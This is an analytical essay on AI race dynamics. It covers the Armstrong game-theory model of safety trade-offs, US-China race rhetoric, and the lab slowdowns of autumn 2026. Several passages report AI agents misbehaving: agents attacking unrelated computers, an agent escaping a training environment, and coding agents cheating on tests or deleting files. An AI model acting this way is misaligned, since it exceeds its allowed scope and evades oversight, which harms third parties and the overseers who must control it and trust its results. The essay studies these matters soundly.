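|---|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, or how good it is at building AI | 0 to μ |
| s | The level of safety a team chooses | 0 to 1 |
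| μ | The highest possible capability | Above 0 |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory | 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second best | 0 to μ |

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Safety lowers the score because precautions take time and resources. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever the losers' safety levels.

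A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

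### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It would choose one just below that, because going lower would add risk for no benefit. The follower therefore has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that result at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
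- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI is then safe with a probability of about s − Δ, and it values that result at 1, so this option is worth s − Δ.

Undercutting is better when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader will lose the race if it chooses more safety than Δ/e, and it has no reason to choose less, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could then win only by undercutting the leader with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader had chosen full safety, undercutting would have been worth 0.8 to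 the follower and holding back only 0.5.

The stronger team always wins in this equilibrium, but it gives up safety to keep the other from overtaking it. A larger lead or less enmity makes the result safer. The model therefore gives some support both to extending the United States' lead and to improving its relations with China.

### A leader that misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams in this version of their model know the size of the gap. Extending the model can show what happens if the leader is wrong, for example if it is 0.3 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead.

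| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety if the leader knows its true lead | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Safety if it believes its lead is 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of disaster with the true belief | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of disaster with the false belief | 80% | 90% |

The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won anyway. At enmity 0.5, its mistake cuts the leader's expected value from 0.6 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.1.

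The opposite mistake, a leader overestimating its lead, can make disaster less likely, so overestimating a rival isn't automatically more cautious. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead, believes it is 0.3 ahead, and so chooses safety of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. A follower that knows the truth can win with safety of just under 0.5. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 50%, instead of the 80% it would have been if the leader had judged its lead correctly. This depends on the leader choosing once and never noticing the follower catching up, which is unlikely in practice.

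A mistake like the first happened in the Cold War. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Americans who think China has the best AI models are making a similar mistake. Their belief affects safety only if the people who run AI labs and write policy share it, or give in to voters who do.

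### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions in which teams know less. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, then raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains ε × se/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because it would have won one time in n anyway and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and every team chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1.

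In the other version, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. Setting μ to 1 in the formulas for all three versions gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
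| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues find, to their surprise, that disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Knowing every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other quantities. It is more dangerous when μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if it knows both. The risk is higher because a careless team can then win whenever the top two are close, rather than only when every team is weak, which is rare.

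Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. It can make one less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning (a high μ), because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams.

### What the model leaves out

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, whereas in the model safety only slows a team down. A coding agent that cheats on its tests or deletes files is a bad product, so the company that fixes it may sell more. Safety can also attract recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top", as he calls it, works best for precautions that recruits and customers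 can see. A company gains less from delaying a model over a danger that may never appear.

Teams in the Armstrong model also choose only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, where careful developers spend more and advance more slowly than careless ones. A disaster in that race hurts only the careless developer, whereas in the Armstrong model it hurts everyone. Repeated rounds let a team reward a rival's caution or copy its carelessness, and people seem to do this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices and their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment supports the idea that believing oneself behind is dangerous, although people playing a game have much less to lose than a company or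 a government.

Bargaining could reverse the result about information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than they would be in equilibrium, but don't include such an agreement in their calculations. A team that has made a deal needs to see whether its rival is keeping it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore increase the danger between teams that might cooperate, even if it reduces the danger between teams that never will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model to study another kind of deal, in which the winner promises to share its profits. This would make losing less bad and so reduce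 the reason to neglect safety.

Spying changes the rivals' actual capabilities. If a follower steals the leader's model, the gap shrinks and the leader can do less safety work without losing its lead, so protecting the model's weights is partly a safety measure. Distillation has a similar but weaker effect.

Finally, the model has only one kind of team, while in the real race companies compete within countries that also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The same paper separates a laboratory's reasons to race into impatience for the rewards, harm that falls on other people rather than on the laboratory, and competition with rivals. The first two don't depend on having a rival, so a company that stopped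 believing in the race would still have reasons to move too fast.

### How talk of a race could create one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of a real race from the dangers of describing AI as one. Calling AI a race could be harmful even if nobody were racing yet, because it could persuade people to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that nobody could ever challenge the winner) a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, quotes the phrase and warns that the fiction could become self-fulfilling.

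Belief in a race could make AI more dangerous through a feedback loop. American officials believe that China is racing to AGI, so they restrict its access to chips and remove rules on their own companies. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants permanent dominance and hurry to become self-reliant. American officials then take China's push for self-reliance as proof that it is racing.

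Some evidence supports each step. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2024, a commission advising Congress proposed that the United States run a Manhattan Project for AGI.

China's reaction is harder to observe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is a direct account of American race talk weakening the case for caution in China.

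The Armstrong model may explain why that remark matters so much. In the model, every team has the same enmity, and the leader's safety depends on whether the follower would decide to undercut it. If the model is extended so that the two teams' enmities differ, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity rather than its own. Chinese fear of an American victory would then make an American leader less safe, because Chinese companies would be willing to take more risk to prevent one. American fear of China would not have that effect by itself. An American who wants the leader to have time for safety would therefore avoid telling the Chinese that the United States means to dominate them.

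Opponents of AI regulation have cited the race with China, but it is easy to overstate how much this achieved. In 2024 a campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

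### Whether the rivalry exists anyway

An obvious objection is that the United States and China would be rivals even if nobody called it a race. They have opposing armies, competing companies and a long quarrel over Taiwan, and both governments can see that AI could be useful in war without any talk of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this in 2018, writing that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals.

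An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that the first country to build AGI would gain a nearly unlimited advantage, so each side has reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. It calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which each government knows the technology is unsafe but fears the other's success more. In the Armstrong model, that would mean enmity of about 1 or higher. But the conclusion depends on the advantage being that large and on both governments believing it is. China's latest five-year plan promises to "explore development paths" for AGI, but Transformer found no sign that the state is gathering computing power for a single national effort.

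The disagreement is partly about how each country ranks four possible outcomes. These are two possible American rankings, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for the United States | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and China goes slowly | 4 | 3 |
| Both go slowly | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It goes slowly and China races | 1 | 1 |

Race talk can create a race only if the real situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for the United States whatever China does, so race talk makes little difference because even a perfectly informed American would race. In an assurance game, the United States should race if China races and go slowly if China goes slowly, so its choice depends on what Americans believe China will do.

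*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as a central assumption of those who favour racing. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller benefits than people expect, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If racing while China held back could still cause a disaster that killed Americans, the United States could easily be better off if both countries went slowly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would shorten the time for safety research, encourage secrecy and hinder cooperation between the two countries on that research. The argument is convincing if the risk of losing control of AI is substantial and cannot be removed while racing, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny would still have reason to prefer winning alone.

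### Whether slowing alone would help

Another reply is that racing is dangerous but stopping alone would be worse, because a less careful developer would take the lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this with numbers. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic is first and a 60% chance when anyone else is, then dropping out lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

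The Armstrong model can produce the same result. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader drops out, the second team leads by only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. But if the third team's capability were 0.4, the second team would lead by 0.4 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. Whether dropping out is harmful therefore depends on how close the remaining competitors are to each other, and the leading American companies are very close.

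The reply is a much weaker argument against all developers slowing down together. The commenter's numbers leave out that option, which might be safer than either of the two they cover. They also depend on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Executives at several companies probably believe this about their own company, and they can't all be right.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. This second objection is hard to answer, because the more powerful someone expects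 AI to be, the more reason they have both to fear a Chinese victory and to doubt that an American victory would leave Americans in charge.

### What the companies did in autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to make slowing possible.

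Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was speeding up the development of the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had objected to slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the familiar objection that China would benefit.

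On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had caused it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

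OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. It also revealed that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

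| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it had already done alone | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Paused work on its best models in September |
| What it said about other companies | American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart | Shared rules are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind |
| What it said about other countries | Authoritarian states must not build AI first, but the United States should seek safety coordination with China | Countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems |
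| What it left open | How to check an agreement with China | Where the first limit should be, who would enforce it and what would happen to a company that broke it |

These events are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that believing in a race makes developers careless. Amodei believes in the race with China as firmly as anyone in the industry, yet he delayed a model. OpenAI paused even though it said this came "at a real competitive cost". In December it still had the second-highest-scoring model on the main combined index, so it stayed near the front despite the short pause.

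But belief in the race did limit what Amodei was willing to do. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan assumes that an American pause might change China's behaviour, which Amodei treats mostly as a constraint. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is no direct evidence about how China would respond.

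Judging by Amodei's own figures, American rivals seem to limit Anthropic more than Chinese ones do. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that, but a much larger part of a lead over OpenAI or Google. An agreement among the American companies could therefore allow a considerably longer delay without letting China pass them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. How much caution is possible depends on the size of the lead, and if it is closer to the three months that Raschka measured for released models, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

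The delays may have been too small to test either side's argument. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

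Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, although Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that they had been trading for less than two weeks. Investors may have approved of the caution or expected it to cost very little. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a model and needed the time for other work anyway. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic may be able to find out. A delay that continued well beyond January, with no rival joining in, would be much better evidence that a company can slow down alone.
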